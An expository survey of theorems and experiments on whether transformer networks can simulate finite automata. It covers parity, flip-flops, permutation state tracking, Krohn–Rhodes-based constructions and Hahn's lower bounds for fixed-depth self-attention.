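# Can transformers implement finite-state algorithms? What the theorems, training experiments and interpretability studies show

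## Finite automata, self-attention and the questions that connect them

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine with a small, fixed memory. It reads a sequence of symbols from left to right and is always in one of finitely many states. Turnstiles and the pattern matchers in text editors work this way. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, instead processes all the positions of its input at the same time, through a fixed number of layers, and has no running memory that passes from one symbol to the next. Whether such a network can still do what a finite automaton does is a question in theoretical computer science. The question also matters in practice, because much of what people ask of language models, such as following a variable through a program or keeping track of who holds what in a story, amounts to updating a state one step at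 a time.

### Automata and four examples

An automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite input alphabet Σ, a starting state q_0 and a transition function δ. If σ_t is the symbol at step t, then

q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t).

The next state depends only on the current state and the current symbol. An automaton that answers yes or no has some states marked as accepting, and it accepts a string if reading that string leaves the automaton in one of them. A regular language is the set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study a stricter task they call simulation, in which the network must correctly output the whole run of states q_1, …, q_T for every possible input of length T. State tracking is the general name for working out which state a system is in after a sequence of updates.

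Four small automata come up again and again in this research.

Parity's state is a single bit. Input 1 flips the bit and input 0 leaves it alone, so δ(q, 0) = q and δ(q, 1) = 1 − q. Starting from 0, the state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe it as a world containing one light switch. Parity is awkward because changing any one input symbol, however far back, changes the answer.

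The flip-flop is a one-cell memory. Each input either writes a value into the cell or leaves it unchanged, so the state is always the value written most recently. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) represents this as text in which instructions (w for write, r for read, i for ignore) alternate with bits. After "w 1 i 0 i 1 r", the only correct next symbol is 1, because the last write was a 1 and the bits after each i don't affect the state.

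The language (ab)* consists of the strings made by repeating ab any number of times, including zero. Its automaton has three states: one where the next symbol must be a, one where it must be b, and an error state that the machine never leaves. Recognizing this language doesn't require counting. A string falls outside it only if it starts with b, ends with a, or has the same letter twice in a row, and each of these faults can be found by checking the first symbol, the last symbol, or two adjacent symbols. The similar-looking language (aa)* contains the strings with an even number of a's, so recognizing it is the parity problem again.

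In the cup game, someone takes a row of cups and swaps them two at a time, and the player must say where each cup ends up. The possible rearrangements of n cups form the symmetric group S_n, which has 6 elements for three cups and 120 for five. The result depends on the order of the swaps. If the cups start as A, B, C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) write a rearrangement as a string of digits giving each object's new place, so 42315 moves the first object to place 4 and leaves the second in place 2. Applying 42315 and then 12534 is equivalent to applying 32514, which turns ABCDE into DBAEC. Every rearrangement can be made by a chain of swaps. Different chains can produce the same rearrangement, but they all have an even number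 of swaps or all have an odd number, and this is called the rearrangement's parity.

The cup game has the same structure as Python code that swaps list entries or a story about five people trading coins. Merrill and colleagues give a text version that lists swaps of balls and ends with the question of where ball 5 is. Some researchers use the game itself. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) includes videos of three cups. In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), a control network receives the coordinates of five cups during up to 16 swaps of neighbours and must then reach for the cup with the ball.

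### From states to maps

There is a second way to look at an automaton, and most of the theory depends on it. Each input symbol σ defines a function on the set of states, the one that takes q to δ(q, σ). A string of symbols defines a function too: apply the functions of its symbols one after another. The transition monoid is the collection of all functions that input strings can produce in this way, with composition as the operation. (A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element. Here the identity comes from the empty string, which leaves every state where it is.)

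The collection is finite, since a set of |Q| states has only |Q|^|Q| functions to itself, and it is often much smaller than this bound. Parity has two maps, "leave" and "flip". The flip-flop with a one-bit cell has three, "leave", "set to 0" and "set to 1". For (ab)*, only six of the 27 possible maps on three states occur: those of the empty string, a, b, ab, ba and aa. The map for aa sends every state to the error state. The monoid can also be larger than the set of states. Following one ball under five cups takes only five states, but the swaps generate all 120 permutations of them.

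The word problem for a monoid is the task of computing the product m_1 m_2 … m_n of a given sequence of its elements. Applying the product to q_0 gives the final state, so this is state tracking in algebraic form. Because composition of maps is associative, the product can be computed in parts. For example, (m_1 m_2)(m_3 m_4) gives the same result as multiplying one element at a time, and the two brackets can be computed simultaneously. In contrast, the formula q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t) computes each state from the previous one, so applying it directly means working from left to right.

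### A ladder of difficulty

Automata differ greatly in how hard they are for a parallel machine to simulate, and the number of states is a poor predictor of this difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts automata by their monoids into four classes, each containing the one before it, and pairs each class with a way of updating variables in a program.

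| Class | Typical update in a program | Test on the monoid M | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | write once: let x = 4 | xM = yM only if x = y | "has an a occurred yet?" |
| aperiodic | overwrite: x = 4, later x = 2 | for every x, some n has xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ | flip-flop, (ab)* |
| solvable | increment: x = x + 5 modulo n | every group inside M is solvable | parity, three cups |
| general finite | swap x and y | none | five cups |

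An r-trivial automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. In the table, xM is the set of maps reachable from x by reading further input, so the test rules out two different maps that can each be reached from the other. The language (ab)* fails the test because reading b after a gives the map of ab, and reading another a gives the map of aba, which is the same as the map of a.

Aperiodic automata can move back and forth between states, but they cannot count modulo any number greater than one. After enough repetitions of any input string, repeating it again does not change the state. This holds for (ab)* because aa and aaa both send every state to the error state, and abab has the same effect as ab. It fails for parity because each additional flip changes the state again. The languages that aperiodic automata recognize are also called star-free.

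An automaton is solvable if it can be built from flip-flops and modular counters alone. This description rests on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem about breaking automata into simple components. The three-cup game is a solvable automaton because its six rearrangements split into a counter modulo 2, which tracks whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and a counter modulo 3, which tracks how far the row has rotated. The first counter controls the direction of the second.

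With five cups, no such splitting exists, because the 60 rearrangements with even parity form a group, A5, that cannot be broken down into counters. Merrill and colleagues use A5 in their experiments as the smallest case of its kind. The label "swap x and y" in the bottom row therefore needs a qualification, since swapping takes a task out of the solvable class only when at least five things can change places. Tracking five cups is already as hard, in the circuit-complexity sense, as tracking any finite automaton (the technical term is NC1-complete).

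### What a transformer layer does

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector of d numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the symbol's position. This gives a vector x_i for each position i. Each layer then updates these vectors, first with self-attention and then with a feedforward network.

In self-attention, three trained matrices convert each x_i into a query u_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. (The usual letter for the query is q, which would clash with the states of the automaton.) For each position i and each position j up to and including i, the layer computes

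s_{ij} = u_i · k_j / √d_k

α_{ij} = exp(s_{ij}) / Σ_{m≤i} exp(s_{im})

a_i = W_O Σ_{j≤i} α_{ij} v_j

where d_k is the length of the key vectors and W_O is one more trained matrix. The score s_{ij} measures how well the query at i matches the key at j. The second line, the softmax, converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the third takes the weighted average of the values. Because the sums stop at i, no position receives information from later ones, which is what "causal" means in this setting. A layer normally has several such heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs.

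The feedforward network treats each position separately and applies the same function everywhere:

F(x) = W_2 max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.

The feed-forward layer can act as a lookup table on the contents of the vector at each position, but only attention moves information between positions.

Both stages add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so x_i becomes x_i + a_i, and then x_i + F(x_i). The vector updated this way through all the layers is called the residual stream. Liu and colleagues think of it as a workspace in which later layers still have access to the original symbol and everything that earlier layers computed. Real transformers also rescale the vectors at each stage (layer normalisation), which some proofs leave out and others use.

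### Fixed depth against growing length

The natural neural counterpart of an automaton is the recurrent neural network (RNN), which updates a hidden vector by h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t). This is the automaton's update equation with vectors in place of states. If g can represent the automaton's transition function δ, the RNN can simulate the automaton on inputs of any length. However, processing T symbols takes T sequential steps, because each update depends on the previous hidden vector.

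A transformer with L layers takes L sequential steps, however long the input is. With as many layers as symbols, it could copy the RNN by computing q_1 in layer 1, q_2 in layer 2 and so on. But Liu and colleagues point out that in practice the input may have thousands of symbols and the network as few as six layers. This mismatch is why transformers train so quickly on parallel hardware and also why their ability to track state is in doubt.

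What a recurrent network can compute depends on how much it can change its state in a single update. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba have an update that looks recurrent, but it is linear in the previous state and otherwise tightly restricted. Merrill and colleagues proved that these models, with a fixed number of layers, face much the same limits as transformers.

### Idealised attention and finite numbers

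Proofs about transformers often replace the softmax with something easier to analyse, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a head computes the scores 2, 5, 5 and 1 for four positions. Soft attention, which actual networks use, gives them weights of about 0.02, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.01. Unique hard attention puts all its weight on one position with the top score and needs a rule for ties; if the rightmost wins, the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Averaging hard attention shares the weight equally among the tied positions, so the weights are 0, ½, ½ and 0. Multiplying all the scores by a larger and larger factor brings soft attention closer to this last pattern. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), cites an argument that trained transformers behave roughly like averaging hard attention.

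The running examples show why the difference matters. Rightmost hard attention works well for the flip-flop because, if every write instruction gets a high score, the head returns the latest one. It doesn't help with counting, since the head reads only one position. A head that averages over all positions is better suited to counting than to the flip-flop. It returns the fraction of 1s in the input, from which later layers might recover a count and then its parity.

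However, averaging is limited by numerical precision. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which a computer must store in finitely many bits. With eight binary digits after the point and ordinary rounding, 1/n becomes zero once n exceeds 512. Theorists handle this in one of three ways. Under fixed precision, every number has a constant number of bits, however long the input. Under log precision, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of n, which is enough to represent a position or a count (about 20 bits for a million symbols). Mixed precision uses a constant number of bits everywhere except inside the attention sum.

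Real hardware has fixed precision, but log precision may be the better model at realistic input lengths, since 32 bits are enough to number four billion positions. Neither assumption is obviously the right one, and a claim that transformers can or cannot simulate some automaton means little unless we know which precision and which kind of attention it assumes.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

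Can transformers compute parity? The published answers seem to contradict one another. Strobl and colleagues list a 2022 construction by Chiang and Cholak of a soft-attention transformer that recognises parity. They also cite experiments by Bhattamishra and others in which transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Liu and colleagues, for their part, trained shallow transformers to better than 99% accuracy on strings of 100 symbols, and found that accuracy fell sharply on lengths absent from training. All of this can be true at once, because the word "can" hides four questions:

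1. Existence: does some setting of the weights compute the right answer on every input? If so, the task is expressible.
2. Training: does gradient descent on examples find such a setting?
3. Length: does a network trained on short inputs stay correct on longer ones? This is length generalisation.
4. Mechanism: which algorithm does the trained network use?

If no weights compute a function at all lengths, no amount of training will produce a network that does. Even when such weights exist, training may not find them, and its success depends on details such as how much feedback each example provides. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the correct state at every position as feedback, and they suggest that earlier experiments may have failed because they lacked it.

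Existence theorems also differ in what they guarantee about length. Liu and colleagues define a solution as a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, and some of their constructions grow wider as T grows. Such a family shows that a suitable network exists for each length, but it doesn't show whether a network trained at length 100 will work at length 200.

Impossibility theorems concern inputs of unbounded length. Strobl and colleagues explain that this is necessary because capping the length makes every language finite, which removes the distinctions between classes. The theorems therefore establish that a network must eventually fail as inputs get longer, but not whether it is perfect up to length 50 or up to length 50,000.

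Correct outputs also don't show which algorithm a network uses. For the cup game, Li and colleagues describe four candidates. The network might apply the rearrangements in order, one per layer; do everything in a constant number of layers, which is possible for three cups; multiply neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then pairs of pairs; or work out the parity of the result first and fill in the rest by pairwise multiplication. Researchers have to examine the network's internal vectors to tell these apart. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity off those vectors, can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, they have to overwrite the vectors and check whether the output changes.

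The algorithm a network learns also affects how well it handles longer inputs. Liu and colleagues suspected that their parity networks first count the 1s and then look up whether the count is odd, and they found that accuracy dropped on counts that were rare in training. Such a network can be almost perfect on familiar inputs and still not have learned the answer for a count one higher than any it saw in training.

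## How self-attention layers can simulate an automaton

A network that makes one transition per layer needs as many layers as there are input symbols. Liu and colleagues asked how much shallower a network can be. They call a family of networks, one for each input length T, a shortcut if every network in it simulates the automaton exactly and the number of layers grows more slowly than T. They also want layer width to grow no faster than a polynomial in T, the number of states and the number of symbols. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because a very wide network of constant depth could memorise the answer to every possible input, of which there are about 10³⁰ for 100 binary symbols.

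Under these conditions, every finite automaton has a shortcut with about log T layers, and every solvable automaton has one whose depth does not grow with T. In the logarithmic-depth construction, each attention head attends to a single position. The constant-depth construction also needs heads that average over the whole input.

### Logarithmic depth for every automaton

The general construction stores maps instead of states. At the start, the vector at position t holds the map that the symbol σ_t defines on the states, written as a list of its values. In the three-cup game, for example, the state is the place of the ball, 1, 2 or 3. Swapping the first two places is written as 213, swapping the last two as 132, and swapping the outer two as 321.

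In layer l, each position t takes the map it already holds and the map held 2^(l−1) positions earlier, and composes the two. Before layer 1 every position holds the map of one input. After layer 1 it holds the product of the last two inputs, after layer 2 the product of the last four, and after layer l the product of the last 2^l. Once 2^l reaches T, every position covers the whole input up to that point. Eight swaps therefore take three layers:

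| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input swap | 213 | 132 | 321 | 321 | 213 | 321 | 213 | 321 |
| After layer 1 (last 2 swaps) | 213 | 312 | 312 | 123 | 312 | 231 | 312 | 231 |
| After layer 2 (last 4 swaps) | 213 | 312 | 132 | 312 | 231 | 231 | 231 | 312 |
| After layer 3 (last 8 swaps) | 213 | 312 | 132 | 312 | 321 | 123 | 213 | 231 |

The bottom right entry combines positions 4 and 8 in the row above, which both hold 312. The first four swaps take a ball from place 1 to place 3, and the last four take a ball from place 3 to place 2, so the combined map starts with 2. The same calculation for places 2 and 3 completes the entry, 231.

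The first digits of the last row give the full sequence of states for a ball that starts at place 1, which goes to 2, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2 and 2. The second and third digits do the same for balls that start at places 2 and 3. Positions near the beginning have nothing far enough back to combine with, so the proof adds T padding positions in front of the input. Liu and colleagues fill these with the map that sends every state to q_0. The table instead uses the do-nothing map 123, which is easier to follow and sends the ball to the same places.

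Each layer needs attention to fetch the earlier map and a feedforward network to compose it with the current one. The construction places the positions at equal distances around a circle, with position t at the angle πt/T. When T is 8, neighbouring positions are 22.5 degrees apart. To look back by one, two or four positions, the layer rotates the keys by 22.5, 45 or 90 degrees, so that the query at position t lines up exactly with the key from the right position. A second head attends to position t itself and retrieves the map already there. Softmax always leaves some weight on the wrong positions, and for long inputs the right position's score exceeds its neighbours' by only about 5/T². The construction therefore multiplies all scores by a factor that grows roughly as T² log T. A small error remains, but the feedforward network gives the correct output even when its inputs are slightly off.

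To compose an earlier map g with a later map f, the feedforward network uses the identity

f(g(q)) = Σ_{q'} max(0, f(q') + |Q|·[g(q) = q'] − |Q|)

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Only the term with q' = g(q) survives. In all the others f(q') − |Q| is zero or negative, and the maximum removes it. This takes a number of hidden units of order |Q|². A lookup table listing every pair of maps would need |Q|^(2|Q|) entries, which is already almost ten million for five states.

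The full bounds are ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers, and feedforward width of order |Q|². Doubling the length of the input adds one layer, so a million symbols need 20. The argument relies only on the fact that composition of maps is associative, so it applies to five cups as well as three.

However, the weights are specific to one length T, because the spacing of the positions on the circle, the rotation in each layer and the factor that sharpens the softmax all depend on T.

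### Counting and remembering in one layer

Some automata need far less depth. Parity needs only one layer, because a head with uniform attention can count the 1s and the feedforward network can output whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues used a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes to work out how far this idea extends.

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem says that a cascade of simpler automata can simulate any finite automaton. A cascade is a chain in which each component sees the input symbol and the states of the components before it. Component i receives the symbol

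σ^(i) = φ_i(q^(1), …, q^(i−1), σ)

where φ_i is a fixed function and q^(j) is the state of component j. No component ever affects an earlier one. At the end, another fixed function converts the states of all the components into the state of the original automaton.

The components are permutation-reset automata, in which every input either permutes the states or sends them all to a single state. The transformer proof uses a version of the theorem with at most 2^|Q| components, each with at most |Q| states, arranged in at most |Q| levels. The permutations in each component form a group that occurs inside the original transition monoid. If all these groups are solvable, the automaton is also called solvable, and the groups break down further into modular counters. The decomposition resembles the factorisation of whole numbers into primes, and in both cases knowing that the factors exist doesn't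 give a way to find them.

For a solvable automaton, then, a transformer needs only a modular counter, a flip-flop and a way to join them.

A counter modulo n receives numbers from 0 to n − 1 and keeps their running total modulo n. Uniform attention at position t returns the average of the inputs so far, which is the total divided by t. The division is a nuisance because t changes from position to position. The construction gets around it with one padding position whose value is zero and whose score at position t is log(2T − t). Since the t real inputs each have score 0, the denominator of the softmax is

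e^{log(2T − t)} + t·e⁰ = (2T − t) + t = 2T,

and every position receives its total divided by the same number, 2T.

The feedforward network must then compute the total's remainder modulo n, the step whose width grows with T. The total can take up to nT different values. As it rises, the remainder climbs to n − 1, drops to 0 and climbs again, about T times. For a single-number input, a feedforward network with one hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces. Each hidden unit adds at most one bend, so the network needs more units each time the pattern repeats. The construction in the proof uses 4nT units, or 800 for parity on 100 symbols. The width no longer depends on T if the network also has some units with a periodic activation, such as sine.

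The flip-flop uses attention in the opposite way, to select one position. Write ⊥ for an input that leaves the memory unchanged. The head gives position j the score

c·(j/T − [σ_j = ⊥])

with a large constant c. Writes get positive scores that rise with j, and inputs of type ⊥ never score above zero, so the latest write wins. For the five inputs 1, ⊥, 0, ⊥, ⊥ the scores before multiplication by c are 0.2, −0.6, 0.6, −0.2 and 0, and the head returns the 0 written at the third position. If no write has happened yet, the head lands on an input of type ⊥, and the construction gives all of these the value q_0. The gap between neighbouring writes is 1/T, so c has to grow slightly faster than T to make the softmax sharp enough. The feedforward network only rounds the result, and its width of 4|Q| does not depend on the length.

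### Joining the parts

Liu and colleagues explain the joining step with a car on a circular road. One kind of input moves the car forward and another reverses its direction. The direction depends on the parity of the number of reversals so far, so one layer can compute it for every time step at once. Each forward move then counts as +1 or −1, depending on the car's direction, and a modular counter adds these up to give the car's position.

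The three-cup game has the same structure as a road with three positions. Number the swaps 0 for the first two places, 1 for the last two and 2 for the outer two. Doing swap i and then swap j rotates the row by j − i steps, where one step (312) moves every cup one place to the left and sends the first cup to the end. After an even number of swaps k_1, k_2, k_3, …, the total rotation is therefore −k_1 + k_2 − k_3 + k_4 and so on, modulo 3. After an odd number the same sum applies, with one extra swap of the first two places at the end. For the eight swaps used earlier, the four layers compute:

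| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the swap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 1: parity of the swap count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2: number with its sign, modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 3: running total, modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 4: arrangement | 213 | 312 | 132 | 312 | 321 | 123 | 213 | 231 |

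The last row agrees with the result of the logarithmic construction. Layers 1 and 3 are the two counters. Layers 2 and 4 are small lookup tables that change the sign and combine rotation with parity, and they move no information between positions. (Here the parity simply alternates, because every input is a swap. If some inputs left the cups alone, layer 1 would have to count.)

Four layers are enough for any number of swaps. The logarithmic construction needs three layers for eight swaps, four for 16 and 20 for a million. But the counter modulo 3 in the four-layer construction uses 12T hidden units for T swaps, which is 96 for eight swaps and 12 million for a million, while the logarithmic construction needs only a few dozen at any length.

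The same four-stage method works for any group that splits into two parts, one of which only relabels the inputs of the other. Some solvable groups do not split this way, and the smallest of these in which the order of multiplication matters is the quaternion group, which has eight elements. For these groups, the proof runs several copies of one part side by side, and the other part permutes the copies.

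The components of a cascade can contain resets as well as permutations. One way to handle both is to compute the running product of the permutations while ignoring the resets. A flip-flop head then finds the latest reset and retrieves the running product at that position. Cancelling this earlier product from the current one leaves the product of the permutations since the reset, and applying that to the state the reset produced gives the current state.

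Simulating a solvable group G takes at most 3 log₂|G| layers, because each step in breaking G down into counters at least halves the group's size. A group of permutations of |Q| states has at most |Q|! elements, so simulating it takes O(|Q| log |Q|) layers. The cascade has at most |Q| levels, so the total depth is O(|Q|² log |Q|), regardless of input length.

The width bound given by Liu and colleagues is much worse, at |Q|^O(2^|Q|) plus a term proportional to T. For five states, 5^(2⁵) = 5³² is about 2 × 10²², and the constant hidden by the O could make the bound larger. The theorem shows that constant depth is possible for every solvable automaton, but the network it describes can be built only if the automaton is tiny or has a convenient structure, like the three-cup game. The method doesn't apply to automata that aren't solvable, such as the five-cup game, and most complexity theorists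 believe that no other constant-depth method exists for them.

Little in these constructions is specific to transformers. Any network that can imitate logic gates could embed the same circuits, and the underlying ideas come from David Barrington and Denis Thérien's 1988 work on circuits for multiplying in finite monoids. The transformer does need fewer weights than an ordinary feedforward network, which would need separate weights for each position. A transformer can count or find the latest write by applying one small set of attention weights at every position.

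### Two layers for a walk between walls

The Krohn–Rhodes route can also use more layers than necessary. One example is an automaton that tracks a walker on a line of n places, who moves left or right at each step and stays put when a wall is in the way. This automaton is aperiodic, and its cascade needs a depth that grows with n. Liu and colleagues remark that it is an extreme case for the decomposition they rely on, but they found a transformer that simulates it in two layers for every n and every T.

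A running total of the moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left, goes wrong each time the walker bumps into a wall, but it correctly tracks the walker's movement after the most recent contact with a wall. The first layer therefore computes running totals with uniform attention, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall.

The totals ignore the walls, but we can still use them to find a time when the walker was at one. We go backwards from the present until the totals have covered a range of n − 1, the distance between the walls. If the highest total came after the lowest, the walker was at the right wall when the total peaked, because a net rise of n − 1 is enough to reach it from anywhere. If the lowest came later, the walker was at the left wall when the total was lowest. The walker hasn't been blocked since then, so the change in the total gives its distance from that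 wall.

Suppose there are four places and the walker starts at place 2, with the moves right, right, right, left, right, right, left. The actual places are 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, and the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3. Going back from the end, the totals cover a range of three when the search reaches the 1 after the first move. The highest value, 4, came later, after the sixth move, so the walker was then at place 4. The total has since dropped by one, which puts the walker at place 3. (To cover the beginning of a walk, one can imagine extra moves before the input that push the walker against a wall and then bring it to its starting place.)

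The two-layer count assumes that the feedforward block can take the maximum of several numbers in one operation. Otherwise, the block needs either width exponential in n or internal depth of order log n. The attention width is proportional to n, and the feedforward width grows with T unless periodic activations are available.

The walk also describes nested brackets of limited depth, since each opening bracket moves one level in and each closing bracket moves one level out. Shunyu Yao and colleagues published a two-layer construction for that case in 2021, and the solution for the walk generalises it. Nobody has characterised the full class of automata that transformers can simulate at a depth that doesn't depend on n or T, and Liu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

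### One set of weights for all lengths

The logarithmic construction leaves open whether a single network could work at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly, can. For every regular language, they construct a network with fixed weights, made up of an eight-layer block and nine final layers. On an input of length n, the network runs the block ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then the final layers once, and it correctly decides whether the string belongs to the language.

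Their construction multiplies maps in pairs. At first all positions are active. In each round, every second active position fetches the map from the active position before it, multiplies the two maps and stays active, while the others become inactive. With the eight swaps, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 hold products of two swaps after the first round, positions 4 and 8 hold products of four after the second, and position 8 holds the product of all eight after the third. When the length isn't a power of two, a marker at the end of the string collects the leftover products. With six swaps, for example, it first collects the product of swaps 5 and 6, and later puts the product of swaps 1 to 4 in front of it.

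To determine whether it stays active, a position counts the active positions up to and including itself and checks whether the count is even. This is the parity problem again, and the proof can't use a feedforward network that grows with the length. Merrill and Sabharwal instead use the positions of the sequence as the lookup table. Each position i first computes its own remainder modulo 2 by finding the nearest position, at or before i, whose number is a multiple of 2 and counting the steps since. A position that holds the count c then attends to position c and copies the remainder stored there. The table grows with the input without adding weights. Seven layers are enough for this, and the same method divides by any whole number m as long as the number to be divided is no larger than the current position.

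Layer normalisation helps make the counting exact. An attention head at position i returns c/i instead of the count c, and a second head can return 1/i. The pair (c/i, 1/i) points in the same direction as (c, 1), and normalisation keeps only the direction, so the dependence on i disappears.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so values from one round of the loop would remain in the next. Part of the block therefore erases them by adding their negatives.

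Merrill and Sabharwal make different assumptions from Liu and colleagues. They keep the residual connections and normalisation of real transformers and don't require special position vectors, but they assume averaging hard attention, log precision and a trained mask that selects which coordinates each layer reads. Their network also outputs one answer at the end of the string instead of the state at every step.

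Using one set of weights costs depth. At length 8 the looped network runs through 33 layers, against three for the network tailored to that length. At a million symbols the figures are 169 and 20. If the weights may differ from layer to layer and from length to length, Merrill and Sabharwal need 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers. By this formula a network with 32 layers can recognise any regular language on inputs of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers on inputs of up to 262,144. (The introduction to their paper gives 107 and 440,000, the values that result if one doesn't round the logarithm up.)

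### Coarser numbers and richer automata

The sharpening factor in the original construction grows roughly as the square of the length, which is far from anything in a trained model. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) removes the need for this factor by writing positions in binary. Points on a circle get closer together as their number grows, but two different binary numbers always differ in at least one digit. Suppose a network uses 20 binary digits, enough for a million positions, and codes them as +1 and −1. A matching position then scores 20, and any other position scores at most 18. This gap of at least 2 doesn't shrink when longer inputs require more digits.

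For every finite automaton and every maximum length n̂, Brösamle and Eckstein obtain a hard-attention transformer whose weights and values passed between layers are all −1, 0 or 1. It has one head per layer, and its depth and width both grow as log n̂. The width has to grow because longer inputs need more binary digits. They also show how to convert this network to ordinary softmax attention with rounded numbers, and calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for inputs of up to about 10³⁸ symbols. The maximum length must still be chosen in advance, and they caution that the result overestimates what transformers learn, since networks are hard to train on automata.

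Because the logarithmic method needs only an associative operation, it also reaches beyond finite automata. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, apply it to weighted automata, which compute a number for each string instead of a yes or no. The state of a weighted automaton is a vector of n real numbers. Each symbol σ has an n × n matrix A^σ, and the value of the string x_1 … x_t is

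f(x) = αᵀ A^{x_1} A^{x_2} … A^{x_t} β

for fixed vectors α and β. A finite automaton is the special case in which the matrices contain only zeros and ones and each moves every state to exactly one state. Hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to sequences, are another case.

Matrix multiplication is associative, so the layers can combine matrices over spans of two, four and eight symbols just as they combined swaps. But the matrix entries are arbitrary real numbers, so a feedforward layer can no longer multiply them using a finite table. Rizvi and colleagues give two solutions, both with O(log T) layers. The first uses hard attention and replaces the feedforward layer with a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of its inputs directly. This simulates the automaton exactly. The second keeps softmax and an ordinary feedforward network, and approximates the states as closely as desired.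 Its width is of order n⁴, and the network does not grow as the permitted error shrinks.

They extend the approximate result to automata that read trees, such as the parse tree of a sentence. These automata compute a state for each subtree from the states of its two branches. The transformer receives the tree as a string with brackets. The result guarantees a transformer of logarithmic depth only for balanced trees, which have about log T levels. A lopsided tree can have nearly as many levels as symbols.

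## What a transformer of fixed depth cannot do

All the constructions in the previous section change with the length of the input, by adding or repeating layers, widening the feedforward networks, or sharpening the attention. But a trained transformer applies the same layers with the same weights to ten symbols and to ten thousand. Researchers have proved limits on such a network in two ways. One argument, based on how attention works, concerns parity, and another, from the theory of Boolean circuits, concerns automata that are not solvable, such as the five-cup game.

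### Hard attention cannot compute parity

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a transformer with unique hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognise parity at every length. The proof assumes nothing about numerical precision, the size of the weights or the functions the feedforward networks compute. Its main idea is to fix some input symbols so that the attention heads always select those and ignore almost all the others.

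Suppose, for example, that a head at each position attends to the latest 1. Fixing every tenth input symbol to 1 leaves 90% of the input free, but the head then never attends more than nine positions back. Its output at each position therefore depends on at most nine of the free symbols.

Hahn showed that a similar approach works for any heads. For any transformer of this kind and any fraction C below 1, we can fix some of the n input symbols so that at least Cn remain free and the output depends on at most c of them, where c does not grow with n. The proof removes one layer at a time. In the first layer, we look for symbols that can attract many heads at once. A probabilistic argument shows that fixing a small share of the input is enough to make each vector in that layer depend on a bounded number of input symbols. We can then treat each vector as a small function of the input and apply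 the same argument to the next layer. The bound c rises steeply with every layer, but it does not depend on n because the number of layers is fixed.

The network therefore cannot compute parity. Once n is large enough, some free symbol has no effect on the output, so flipping it changes the right answer but not the network's, and the network is wrong on one of the two strings. The argument fails for the language of strings that contain no 0, because fixing a single symbol to 0 determines the answer. A hard-attention transformer can recognise that language with one head that searches for a 0.

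This is why the constant-depth constructions for counting needed heads that average.

### Soft attention can be right without being confident

Soft attention gives every position some weight, so fixing symbols can't make a head ignore the rest completely. But the weight on any one position shrinks as the input grows. If all of a head's scores lie between −A and A, then

α_{ij} ≤ e^A / (e^A + (n − 1)e^{−A}) ≤ e^{2A} / (n − 1).

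With A = 2, a single symbol can get at most about 5.5% of the weight in an input of 1,001 symbols, and 0.055% in an input of 100,001.

Hahn used this to prove that changing one symbol changes the network's final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The vector at the changed position may change a lot, but the change affects other positions only through attention, which scales it down by a factor of order n. Later layers multiply the effect by constants that depend on the weights, and with a fixed number of layers those constants don't grow with n. The lemma requires bounded attention scores, so it doesn't apply to the constructions of Liu and colleagues, which multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the input length.

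Changing one symbol in a binary string flips its parity, but when the string is long, the change barely affects the network's final vector. A smooth output function therefore has to give both strings almost the same probability. Hahn considered a network that predicts the next symbol in strings that may end only after an even number of 1s. As the strings get longer, its predictions become no better than those of a model that ignores all the preceding symbols.

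However, this result concerns the probabilities a network assigns, not whether its more probable answer is correct. A network that gives "odd" a probability of 0.5001 for every odd string and 0.4999 for every even one is always right if we take the more probable answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer network that behaves this way and recognises parity at every length with one set of weights.

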